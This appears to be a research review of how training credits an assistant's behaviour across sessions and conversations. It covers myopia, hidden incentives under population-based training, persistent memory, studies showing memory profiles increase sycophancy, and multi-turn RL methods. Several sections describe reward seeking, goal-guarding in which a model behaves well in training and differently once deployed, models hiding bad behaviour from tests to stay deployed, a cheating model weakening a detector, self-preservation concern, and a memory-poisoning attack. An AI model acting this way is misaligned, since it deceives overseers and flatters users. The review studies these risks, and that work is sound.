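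Carlsmith's definition counts only consequences that have already happened when the update takes place, not those a supervisor only predicts. Yet a rater who foresees that the concession will earn goodwill could add the 0.3 to the first session's score, and the update would then match the one for γ = 1. Carlsmith discusses a business version of this, in which a supervisor rewards short-term behaviour that seems likely to bring long-term profit. The model might then learn to pursue long-term profit, or it might just learn what impresses the supervisor. Carlsmith also expects such predictions to be noisier than observed results, which makes it harder to tell which long-term goal the training is instilling.

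Carlsmith describes an incentivized episode as a unit of time for which we know "by definition" that training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about anything beyond it. A commenter on his post objected that no unit shorter than the whole of training has this property. For instance, a developer could inspect a model's internal workings and reward signs that it cares about the distant future. All the rewards would arrive within the episode, but they would push the model towards goals that extend beyond it. The commenter proposed the term "incentivizing episode" instead, because we can know which events cause the updates but not which motivations the updates will favour.

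The objection is right about motivations, and Carlsmith partly anticipates it by granting that a long-term goal may sometimes earn more reward within the episode than a short-term one. But the objection doesn't affect which later rewards enter the update for an earlier action. For a policy gradient, that is usually clear from the training code.

### The game against one's past self

Reading the code can still mislead if other parts of the training process also select behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a test for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is "revealed" if a learning algorithm would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not. With per-session reward, the incentive to concede a trivial error is present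 but hidden.

Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move, which it can't see. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −½. Cooperation has the same structure as the concession, but with a threshold of one half instead of one third. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent was supposed to defect. They counted an algorithm as failing if the agent cooperated more often than it defected.

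The agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The researchers first trained it with REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. The agent passed the test and almost never learned to cooperate.

They then added population-based training, which runs a group of learners in parallel and compares their performance every T steps. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners still used γ = 0, but in large populations with short intervals they often learned to cooperate. The table shows why selection can lead to cooperation. When the method compares the learners' latest rewards, a learner that always cooperates has 0 and one that always defects has −½, so the method copies the cooperator.

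Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes. One was that the outer loop, which compares and copies learners, optimizes over a longer period than the learners do. To isolate this cause, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

The other suspected cause was correlation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with the good rewards that earlier cooperation produces. The test used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. It set γ = 0, had no outer loop, and made the agent choose at random one time in ten. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating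 −½, so defecting would look better. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly gets −½ for defecting twice in a row and 0 for cooperating twice in a row. The estimates for the two actions can then stay close together.

In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent failed to learn to defect and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The failure was less common in the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, occurring in 10 of them. The agent always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it one artificial memory of a poor reward for defecting and set its first inherited move to "cooperate". With that start, the failures persisted even when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

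Rewarding an agent only for the present step therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. The agent's behaviour also depends on how the algorithm estimates an action's value and whether some other process selects among the trained models.

### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves them between copies as they learn. A learner that cooperates leaves before the benefit arrives, and the next learner in that copy collects it. Cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage over its rivals, so the outer loop stops favouring cooperation.

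In the game against one's past self, swapping reduced cooperation to near the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agents settled into mostly cooperating. Swapping also worked in a second test, where learners had to predict two numbers and could make one easier to predict later by guessing too high on the other.

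In a simulation of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, showing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A recommender could become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing who used the service and what they liked. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders than ordinary training did, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The user base usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

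Context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning when the researchers used it alone. They think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment drift apart. The best behaviour in one copy then stops being best in another, so a learner that moves between them keeps facing a different task.

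AI assistants with memory may resemble the recommender more than the prisoner's dilemma. Each user builds up a different history, so rotating models among users would also move the models between environments that have drifted apart. But these experiments used tiny learners, and the recommender simulation had the drift built in. They show that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive, but don't estimate how strong this effect would be in a large language model.

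In Carlsmith's example of such a loop, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and the developer keeps whichever does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last would have an edge. Companies also add an outer loop when they run A/B tests that compare versions of an assistant on different groups of users, as do researchers when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith expects many such loops to exert much weaker pressure than the gradient updates. But *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests that when companies repeatedly retrain a recommender, its effective horizon may be the longest horizon of any metric being optimized, even if the algorithm itself is myopic.

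### Reasoning about later reward

In the cases so far, the model could concede without predicting that there would be a next session, because training had reinforced concessions that were followed by higher ratings later. A model might also concede because it aims for higher ratings in later sessions and predicts, during the conversation, that conceding will raise them. This second route to impression management can occur even if training never credited a concession with a later rating.

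Non-myopic behaviour can appear even after purely myopic training. *Open Problems with Myopia*, which discusses agents that place no value on future reward, argues that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. In its main example, pressing a button brings +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But the agent might reason that its predecessor thinks as it does, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too. An agent that refrains would then give up 1 but probably avoid a loss of 10. Or suppose the −10 falls on every step after the thousandth and the agent doesn't know which step it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that point, refraining is better even if it cares only about the present.

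Some evidence suggests that models act on beliefs about what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the automated grader preferred one coding style and the developer's leadership preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, beliefs about the grader are affecting the copies' behaviour.

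Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, but showed no comparable trend for the other authorities. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, the late snapshot's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

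These results concern what a model believes its grader wants. They don't show that it pleases the grader in order to gain something later, because a model that only wants approval would behave the same way. A follow-up from the same project, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, says that current reward-seeking is probably of this simpler kind. It proposes testing whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A similar test could help distinguish the two routes to impression management. If a model stops conceding when told that the user will never return, it may be reasoning about the next session, although a learned habit can also depend on such cues. A model that concedes anyway is probably acting from habit.

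### Reward seekers with short and long horizons

If a model did pursue reward, how far ahead it looked would depend on which reward it wanted. An essay on the online forum LessWrong distinguishes between on-episode reward seekers, which want only the reward that will reinforce their current actions, and beyond-episode reward seekers, which want reward for some larger "self", such as every copy of the model that shares its weights. Both kinds have a reason to protect their reputation between sessions if one reward covers many sessions, but only beyond-episode seekers do if each session is its own episode.

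Several things might make a model pursue reward beyond the current episode. The text it learned from usually treats an AI model as one individual with one name. Developers also train models to have a consistent character, and if they do this before most of the reinforcement learning, the model may already identify with its weights when it starts to pursue reward. As weak evidence, the essay cites a model that researchers deliberately trained to cheat for reward. When asked to help build a detector for such cheating, the model reasoned about how to weaken the detector, even though nobody would use it in that episode.

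Reinforcement learning instead works against beyond-episode reward seeking when episodes affect one another. Some developers train a model to confess, in a separately rewarded episode, to any cheating in the previous one. A beyond-episode reward seeker might hide the cheating so that it can keep cheating, and would then score badly on the confession. Similarly, copies of a model that share a coding project might help each other and do worse on their own subtasks. The essay suggests that current training contains little of this pressure but that future training will contain more.

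A beyond-episode reward seeker could survive such pressure by goal-guarding. It would act like an on-episode reward seeker during training so that training didn't change its goals, and would pursue its wider aims later. The essay gives tentative odds for the three resulting types in near-future deployments. The last column applies them to the user who spotted the trivial error, assuming per-session reward:

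| Type of reward seeker | Credence | Likely response to the user |
|---|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% | Argues |
| Beyond-episode, goal-guarding | 25% | Argues in training, concedes once deployed |
| Beyond-episode, not goal-guarding | 20% | Concedes, and training works against it |

These odds are personal judgements and assume that the model is a reward seeker. One argument for expecting on-episode reward seekers is that planning for other episodes takes reasoning that doesn't increase reward in the current one. A model with longer aims may also wrongly conclude that training is over, or avoid cheating that would increase its reward because it fears discovery. The two motivations are so similar that a small change to the weights could turn one into the other, perhaps before the model has learned to guard its goals. According to the essay, near-future models probably won't be good at guarding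 their goals. The essay also mentions that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

The case for goal-guarding rests mainly on what happens outside the training updates. A model that wants to stay in use has a reason to hide bad behaviour from the developer's tests, while an on-episode reward seeker has no stake in being deployed. If developers discard models that fail the tests, they may therefore keep those that hide their bad behaviour. A reward seeker already has to understand how its evaluators work, so it has much of the knowledge that goal-guarding requires. Its goals could also become longer-term after training, for instance through notes that one copy leaves for another. Redwood Research raises the same possibility for memory banks, and describes a further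 type of model that wants to remain in use even if it gets less reward, which is probably the type most like an employee who wants to keep her job.

Carlsmith thinks training on longer episodes, such as ones lasting a month, makes a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode, because it gets more practice thinking about distant consequences. He calls part of this intuition hazy.

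Per-session reward still has some effect on a model that reasons its way to the concession. The update penalises the concession by 0.1 whatever produced it, so a model that keeps conceding in training will gradually stop. But per-session reward does not discourage ways of winning the user's trust that don't lower the current session's rating, such as a warm closing sentence that she neither likes nor dislikes at the time.

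## What persistent memory carries from one session to the next

Suppose the user who pointed out a trivial error comes back a week later and starts a new session. Four records could connect the two sessions. The assistant may have stored notes about her, and she remembers the exchange herself. If an automated grader scores the second session, its prompt may include a transcript of the first. The developer may also have logs of both. "Memory" in a product description usually means the assistant's notes, but these are the least likely of the four to change how anyone judges the assistant.

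| Record | Does it change the rating of an identical later answer? | Can the evaluator infer a lasting trait of the assistant from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's notes on the user | Not unless the evaluator reads them | Hardly, since they mostly describe the user |
| User's own recollection | Yes | Yes, though habit and attachment also affect her ratings |
| History in an automated grader's prompt | It can, if the grader takes it into account | Yes, if it covers enough of the assistant's conduct |
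| Developer's logs | Not until the developer changes the grader | Yes, and from far more evidence than one user has |

Suppose an assistant has stored notes that a user reads carefully and checks dates. The notes may help it write a better answer next week. But if the answer is word for word what it would have been without them, she has no reason to rate it differently, so the notes don't create carry-over by themselves. Her own memory of the first session can change her rating even if the assistant has stored nothing, as it could before assistants had memory. The notes add information about her that the model can use to adapt its behaviour. They may also make her more inclined to see both sessions as dealings with the same agent, and so to rate the second lower because of problems in the first.

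An automated grader has access only to the history that the developer puts in its prompt. Logs affect the assistant more slowly. A developer with logs of thousands of disputes can check who was right in each, and may conclude that the assistant argues too much. The developer might then retrain the assistant or change the reward model, which is a form of the outer loop described earlier.

### How assistants store and retrieve notes

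*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025), an essay on LessWrong, describes several ways to give a language model memory. Software can summarize earlier work so that it fits in the model's context window, the text the model can take in at once. It can also save past text outside the model and fetch the relevant pieces later (retrieval-augmented generation). A developer can also fine-tune the model's weights on new information.

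Commenters on Herd's essay described ChatGPT's memory as a file of notes, written mostly by the model, that the user can edit, clear or switch off. Soon after the essay appeared, OpenAI gave ChatGPT wider access to a user's other conversations. One commenter concluded from users' experiments that the new system combined retrieval with a written summary of the user. The model either could produce a detail from another conversation or couldn't, and it seemed to draw on only a few conversations at a time, whereas fine-tuning would probably have left vaguer traces of all of them. These are outsiders' inferences from 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the system since.

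If persistent memory only adds text to the model's next prompt, a conversation can give the model more information but doesn't change its weights. The user's actions in April then can't make the model's conduct in March more or less likely to recur unless the developer also trains on those sessions.

The stored information can also be out of date. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 161 tasks that depended on earlier sessions, including planning, scheduling and recommendations. The agents most often failed by skipping necessary tool calls, many of which would have checked facts such as a customer's current membership benefits. They seemed to assume that the stored history was still accurate. The best-performing model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, but all three times on only 48%. The simulated user also has access to past conversations,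 but its opinion of the agent doesn't affect the score, which depends on the final database, the response and the tool calls.

### Credit assignment in Memory-R2

Developers can also train a model to manage its memory. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that memory makes an agent's past actions part of its later environment. The agent reads a multi-session conversation one chunk at a time. The same model picks out facts worth keeping and, in a second role, inserts, updates or deletes entries in a memory bank. A separate model then answers questions using entries from the bank. The reward is the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the answers given and the correct ones, minus a penalty if the bank grows too large.

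The training builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the average of its group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This comparison is fair only if every attempt faces the same situation, but the situations soon differ because the attempts' memories diverge. Suppose a speaker mentions in session 2 that his sister is called Ana, and in session 5 that Ana has moved to Leeds. One attempt keeps the first fact and another deletes it. In session 5, both store the same new entry, "Ana moved to Leeds". When asked where the speaker's sister lives, the first attempt scores 1 and the second scores 0. GRPO then reinforces the session-5 entry in the first attempt and discourages the identical entry in the second, although the mistake was the deletion in session 2.

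Some of these errors may cancel over many attempts, as the inherited reward did in Carlsmith's example of the agent that could give or take. But they make learning noisier, and Yan and colleagues argue that they can also bias it. Their remedy, LoGo-GRPO, combines two comparisons:

1. The global comparison runs several complete attempts. For each session, it scores the final memory bank on the questions whose evidence came from that session. An entry from session 5 therefore gets credit only if the information is still usable at the end.
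2. The local comparison picks sessions at random. For each one, it restores the memory bank from a single attempt as it stood just before the session and reruns only that session several times. All the reruns start from the same bank, so earlier mistakes can't explain the differences between them.

The algorithm scores the local reruns as soon as the session ends. They give a fairer comparison, but only the global comparison passes reward back from later sessions.

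On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the combined method reached an F1 score of 49.7 out of 100, against 46.6 for ordinary GRPO. The share of necessary evidence missing from the memory bank fell from 10.2% to 6.7%. Gradually lengthening the training, from up to 8 sessions to 16 and then 32, mattered more. When training started with 32 sessions, the F1 score on validation data peaked at 47 and then fell to 27, with more than 70% of the necessary evidence missing. Errors in early sessions had spread to later ones. Whether a memory bank contains a fact is fairly easy to check, but a user's slowly changing opinion would be a noisier reward and probably harder to trace to particular actions over 32 sessions.

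The conversations in Memory-R2 are fixed transcripts in which the agent takes no part, so training can make the agent a better note-taker but can't reinforce anything it says to a user. The global comparison could reinforce the agent's remarks if the same model wrote both the replies and the notes, and the final reward came from a user's ratings. A remark in session 3, or a note from that session that the user dislikes contradiction, could then get credit for the ratings in session 30.

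### Rewards for preferences, reactions and accurate notes

Other training methods use rewards that are closer to a user's experience. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a simulated user and an agent work through 20 problems, one per session. Each user has three preferences about the agent's behaviour, such as wanting the key points at the end of a reply. The user keeps a draft answer hidden from the agent and updates it only when a reply is helpful and respects the preferences. If a reply violates a preference, the user says so instead. After each session, the agent writes a reflection on what it learned about the user and adds it to memory.

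Mehri and colleagues trained models to write better reflections. A judge model compares each reflection with the messages in which the user enforced a preference during that session. It rewards the reflection for covering all of those preferences without inventing any, and correct formatting earns a further reward. The reward doesn't depend on what happens in the next session. It also doesn't depend on how the model in training treats the user, because a different model generated the training conversations in advance. Better reflections still helped in later sessions. Adding memory to Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its task success by 1.03% before this training and raised it by 3.43% afterwards.

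*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test VARS, a system that learns from the user's reactions without changing the chat model's weights. VARS stores preferences on cards, for example "when solving algebra, show each step". For each user, it also keeps two lists of numbers that influence which cards it retrieves. One list persists across sessions, and the other resets at the start of each.

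After each reply, VARS checks the user's next message for keywords. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, while "thanks" or "continue" can count for up to +1. If the score is above that user's running average, VARS becomes more likely to retrieve similar cards for them. If it is below, VARS becomes less likely to do so. VARS uses a rule of thumb to reduce the adjustment when the reply, rather than the choice of cards, was probably at fault.

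This reward comes closest to an evaluator's opinion. If a card said that the user likes quick agreement, and using it earned her thanks, VARS would favour such cards even when the agreement was mistaken. But each reaction credits only the choice of cards just before it. The persistent list carries lessons into later sessions, but rewards in those sessions don't credit earlier choices. In tests with 60 simulated users and 60 sessions each, Hao and colleagues found that VARS completed 55.2% of tasks, against 54.4% for a system that used written reflections, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearer benefit was that users wrote about 7% less.

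Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaMem*, instead reward the accuracy of the record, without using the user's reaction. They argue that question answering is a poor reward because questions can't cover every entry and the answering model makes mistakes. They generate artificial conversations, labelled with the changes a good memory manager would make after each session. The software matches the model's entries to the labelled ones by meaning, then checks them for keywords. Suppose the model makes four changes, the labels list five, and the matched entries have a combined keyword score of 3. Precision is then 3/4 and recall is 3/5, and the reward combines them into an F1 score of about 0.67.

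| System | Basis of the reward | When the reward arrives | What it reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R2 | Recall of facts | After the last session, and right after each rerun session | Memory writing |
| MultiSessionCollab | Coverage of the user's stated preferences | After the same session | The reflection on that session |
| VARS | The user's reaction | With the next message | The choice of cards to retrieve |
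| DeltaMem | Match with a labelled record | After the same session | Changes to memory |

Of the four methods, only Memory-R2 credits actions in earlier sessions with reward from later ones, and it does so only for memory writing. None of the four reinforces an agent's earlier behavior towards a user based on how she responds in a later session.

### How stored notes affect agreement with the user

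Stored notes can still change how a model treats a user, because they contain clues about what the user wants to hear. OpenAI has acknowledged that memory can worsen sycophancy, and two studies measure the effect.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 US college students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's actual conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from them. The changes below are regression estimates in percentage points:

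| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than what the model knows about the user. Some of the effect doesn't depend on the user, since unrelated artificial conversations also increased sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

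*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study, has better controls for this. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and labelled the claims in them by validity, to count only inappropriate agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the right user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The match between the profile and the user therefore matters, and prompt length doesn't explain the increase.

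The same study found a weaker effect when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message, with a total increase of only 2.4 to 3.5 points. Even without a profile, conversations that revealed a user's personality raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, including when those conversations came from a different invented user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems should hold back or rewrite profiles when a task calls for correcting the user. They caution that their users were synthetic, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

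Both studies score individual replies from models whose weights stay fixed and that had no later rating to gain, so the extra agreement is not evidence that the models were protecting a reputation. It does show that notes can make a model more agreeable to the current user. Training with per-session reward would reinforce this if users rated such replies highly, but how often they would is uncertain. In three datasets of human preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points and was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

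### Whose reputation is at stake

The four records describe different things. The assistant's notes are mainly about the user. A grader's history describes whichever model produced the transcripts, and a developer can sort logs by model version. The user may know only the product's name, so she associates what she remembers with the brand. If the company replaces the model in April, her irritation at arguing with the old model in March will count against the new one.

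Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, base a general argument on this gap. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools, external memory and the software that connects them. Its operator can change any of these while the name and the ratings stay the same. The memory may also be false. They cite an attack that planted invented memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs, including a lasting identity, past behaviour that predicts future behaviour, sensitivity to sanctions, and a strong deterrent to starting again under a new name. They conclude that language-model agents don't meet these conditions and that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to them.

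Hu and colleagues make a strong case that old ratings may not predict how an agent will behave after a change. Their argument about incentives is weaker. They say that sanctions can't produce lasting change in an agent whose weights are fixed and whose memory an operator can erase. That is true of a deployed model that nobody trains further. But if a developer trains the model on ratings of its earlier conduct, low ratings can make that conduct less likely, whether or not the model feels any loss. This only works if the developer receives the ratings while still training the model that earned them.

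When a company replaces one version of an agent with another, it keeps the name and bears any loss of trust. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice facing an agent, or whoever controls it, when a good reputation brings in business. The agent can stay honest, or it can cheat once and restart from a worse position, perhaps under a new name. Suppose its present reputation is worth 100 in future income, a fresh start is worth 70, and restarting costs 5. Cheating pays if it brings in more than 35. If trust took so long to rebuild that a fresh start was worth only 20, cheating would have to bring in more than 85.

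By this reasoning, the owner of a well-known assistant has a strong reason to protect its reputation, while the operator of an anonymous agent in an open market may have little. But the owner's concern for reputation affects the model only through the owner's decisions, such as what to reward in training and which version to release.

A planned replacement may also change how the model behaves. If it admits errors only to earn higher ratings later, it has less reason to admit them when it will be replaced before the user returns.

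## Rewards for whole conversations and long agent tasks

The memory systems above don't carry credit for an agent's replies from one session to the next, but several training methods use later judgements to credit early replies within a single conversation. They score the whole conversation and then divide the credit among its replies.

### Comparing finished conversations

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) extended RLHF from single answers to conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. A rater comparing two replies to a vague request, one that answers at once and one that asks for more detail, can't tell which is better until she sees how the user responds and what the assistant does next. Lang and colleagues therefore ask the evaluator to compare two finished conversations.

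They describe a conversation as a contextual Markov decision process. The context is the opening prompt, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the assistant's next reply. The transition is the user's reply, which the assistant can influence but not control. After H turns, the evaluator compares two conversations that began with the same prompt and chooses the one it prefers. If H is 1, this is the same bandit problem as RLHF on single answers.

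An early reply gets credit through a Q-function, which estimates how well things will turn out after a given action:

Q(x, y) = the chance that the evaluator prefers the finished conversation to a rival's, if the assistant gives reply y in state x and then carries on as usual

The full version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rival begins at the opening prompt, so a reply has to lead to a conversation that compares well with every course it could have taken from there, including those that never reach state x.

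The resulting algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses the model's current policy as the rival. In each round it multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(ηQ), where η sets the step size, and pulls the result back towards the starting model. Suppose a clarifying question leads to the preferred conversation 60% of the time (Q = 0.6) and an immediate answer 50% (Q = 0.5). With η at 1, and ignoring the pull, one round raises the odds of asking rather than answering by about 11%. Lang and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge to a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time once the penalty for moving away from the starting model is included.

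They tested a version for neural networks in two simulated settings. In Education Dialogue, the model plays a teacher and a second model plays a student who may prefer discussions to lectures. The teacher doesn't know the student's preference in advance, so asking early can improve the rest of the lesson. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences used for training. They mainly compared MTPO with a single-turn method whose judge rated each reply by its likely effect on the whole conversation. The best variant of MTPO won 72% of these comparisons when the models had 770 million parameters (adjustable weights) and more than 90% when they had 3 billion.

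Another single-turn method used a judge that saw what followed each reply. MTPO still won 63% of comparisons against this method, according to a smaller judge model. Lang and colleagues suggest that such judgements go out of date as the model changes. For instance, a question is only worth asking if the model has learned to use the answer.

The judge in Education Dialogue read transcripts, and the student took no test. The judge's instructions emphasized clear and enthusiastic teaching, active participation and a student who feels comfortable. A teacher could therefore win by giving a pleasant lesson, even if the student learned little.

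In Car Dealer, the model sells a car to a simulated customer and the reward is the sale price. A high asking price may look like a bad reply by itself but work well as the start of a negotiation. MTPO was trained only on which of two conversations was better, but it scored about as well as an algorithm trained on the prices (58.6 against 58.4 on the benchmark's scale). Lang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, because the models were small and other language models simulated the people.

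### Crediting one reply with what follows

MTPO needs a second network to estimate how well a conversation is going. REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, avoids this by branching:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two alternative replies, y and y′, at that point.
3. It continues both versions to the end, and a reward model scores each finished conversation.
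4. Training adjusts the model so that its log-odds of writing y rather than y′ change by η times the difference between the two scores.

Both versions share everything before the branch, so the average difference in their scores is the value of choosing y over y′. If the version with a clarifying question scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.6, the target is to increase the question's log-odds by 0.2η.

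Gao and colleagues used REFUEL to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with those of the original. The trained model won 54.6% of comparisons at the first turn and 59.4% at the fifth. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters won 70.4% at the first turn but only 55.4% at the fifth. Each figure comes from 500 conversations, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

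A second test used user questions that were fixed in advance, so the assistant could no longer put the user in a better mood or draw out more information. The reward model still read the whole conversation. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on one dataset and 79.6% on another, against 80.2% and 73.4% for the next best methods. These win rates don't show whether the later replies were better or the earlier ones made the conversation as a whole look better.

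Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score each reply by its simulated consequences:

MR(m) = E[ R(conversation so far + reply m + simulated future) ]

MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward". The conversation's score, R, has three parts. The first measures success at the task, for example by comparing the final answer with a correct solution. The second subtracts up to 1 for length. The third is a score from 0 to 1 that a language-model judge gives for qualities such as engagement. To save computation, the simulation stops after w more turns, so a reply gets no credit for anything it changes after that.

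In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The model can write the code immediately, assuming that she wants lower-case text with common words removed, or it can ask what she wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. A check against the correct solution gives both replies 0, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. With w at 2 or 3, the question scores far higher, since it leads to code that works.

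The trained model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with different assistants. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. One person who used the untrained model complained that it had agreed with nearly everything, so rewarding replies for their later effects on the conversation can reduce empty agreement. But participants rated the quality of documents they had just written with the assistant, and a pleasant session may have raised those ratings too.

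In the simulated document task, the largest gain was in the judge's score for interactivity. A model that Wu and colleagues only prompted to ask questions scored 62 out of 100, and one of the trained models scored 92. Similarity to the target document rose only from 35.0 to 36.8, so parts of the same reward can respond very differently to training. The higher interactivity score isn't evidence of flattery, since Wu and colleagues wanted a more interactive assistant.

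### Why early agreement can earn the same credit as a question

Suppose a user wants help with a business plan and mentions that she expects sales to double every year. The assistant can start writing, ask what the forecast is based on, or say that the forecast sounds right and then start writing. At the end of the conversation, she rates the finished plan:

| First reply | Rating of that reply alone | Rating of the finished plan |
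|---|---|---|
| Starts writing | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Asks about the forecast | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Agrees with the forecast, then starts writing | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The question leads to a better plan. Agreeing leads to exactly the same plan as starting to write, but she rates it higher because she feels that the assistant understands her business.

Training on single replies discourages the question and neither encourages nor discourages the agreement. Training on the final rating compares each outcome with the average of about 0.72, which gives the question an advantage of +0.08, the agreement +0.03, and simply starting −0.12. This reinforces both the question and the agreement, although only the question improved the plan.

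The question scores higher than the agreement but doesn't replace it, because one reply can contain both. If the two effects add up, a reply that praises the forecast and then asks about it would earn 0.95. Any method that relies on her final rating would credit the agreement, whether it compares conversations, branches them or simulates their future, but a comparison with a correct answer, like the one in *CollabLLM*, would not.

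A rating of the whole conversation also comes before she learns whether the forecast was right. That may take a year, and training will have used her rating long before then.

### Newer methods and deployed models

Comparing replies fairly at every turn quickly comes to require a lot of computation. Four alternatives at each of ten turns would mean simulating more than a million conversations. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, avoids this by combining the immediate reward for each reply with the total reward from that turn onwards. An early expression of sympathy can therefore receive credit for both the user's reaction to it and how the rest of the conversation goes.

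*EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply according to how it changes a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the model. Suppose the reward is simply the change in the user's warmth towards the model. If warmth rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.5, the two replies get rewards of +0.2 and −0.1. Even at γ = 0, training would reinforce the first reply, because the reward arrives as soon as the user's opinion improves. Making someone feel better is part of emotional support, but in a tutor or a coding assistant the same reward would directly reinforce impression management.

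*MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent over complete conversations with a learned user simulator. It also turns the simulator's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The notes guide training, but the agent sees only the conversation when it writes a reply. If a note recorded that the user disliked a correction, the agent could learn to correct people less often without seeing the reason.

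The experiments with MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM all used research models. Other developers can now train with CollabLLM using code from the open-source training library verl (*Recipe*, 2025), but this doesn't show that any commercial assistant was trained this way.

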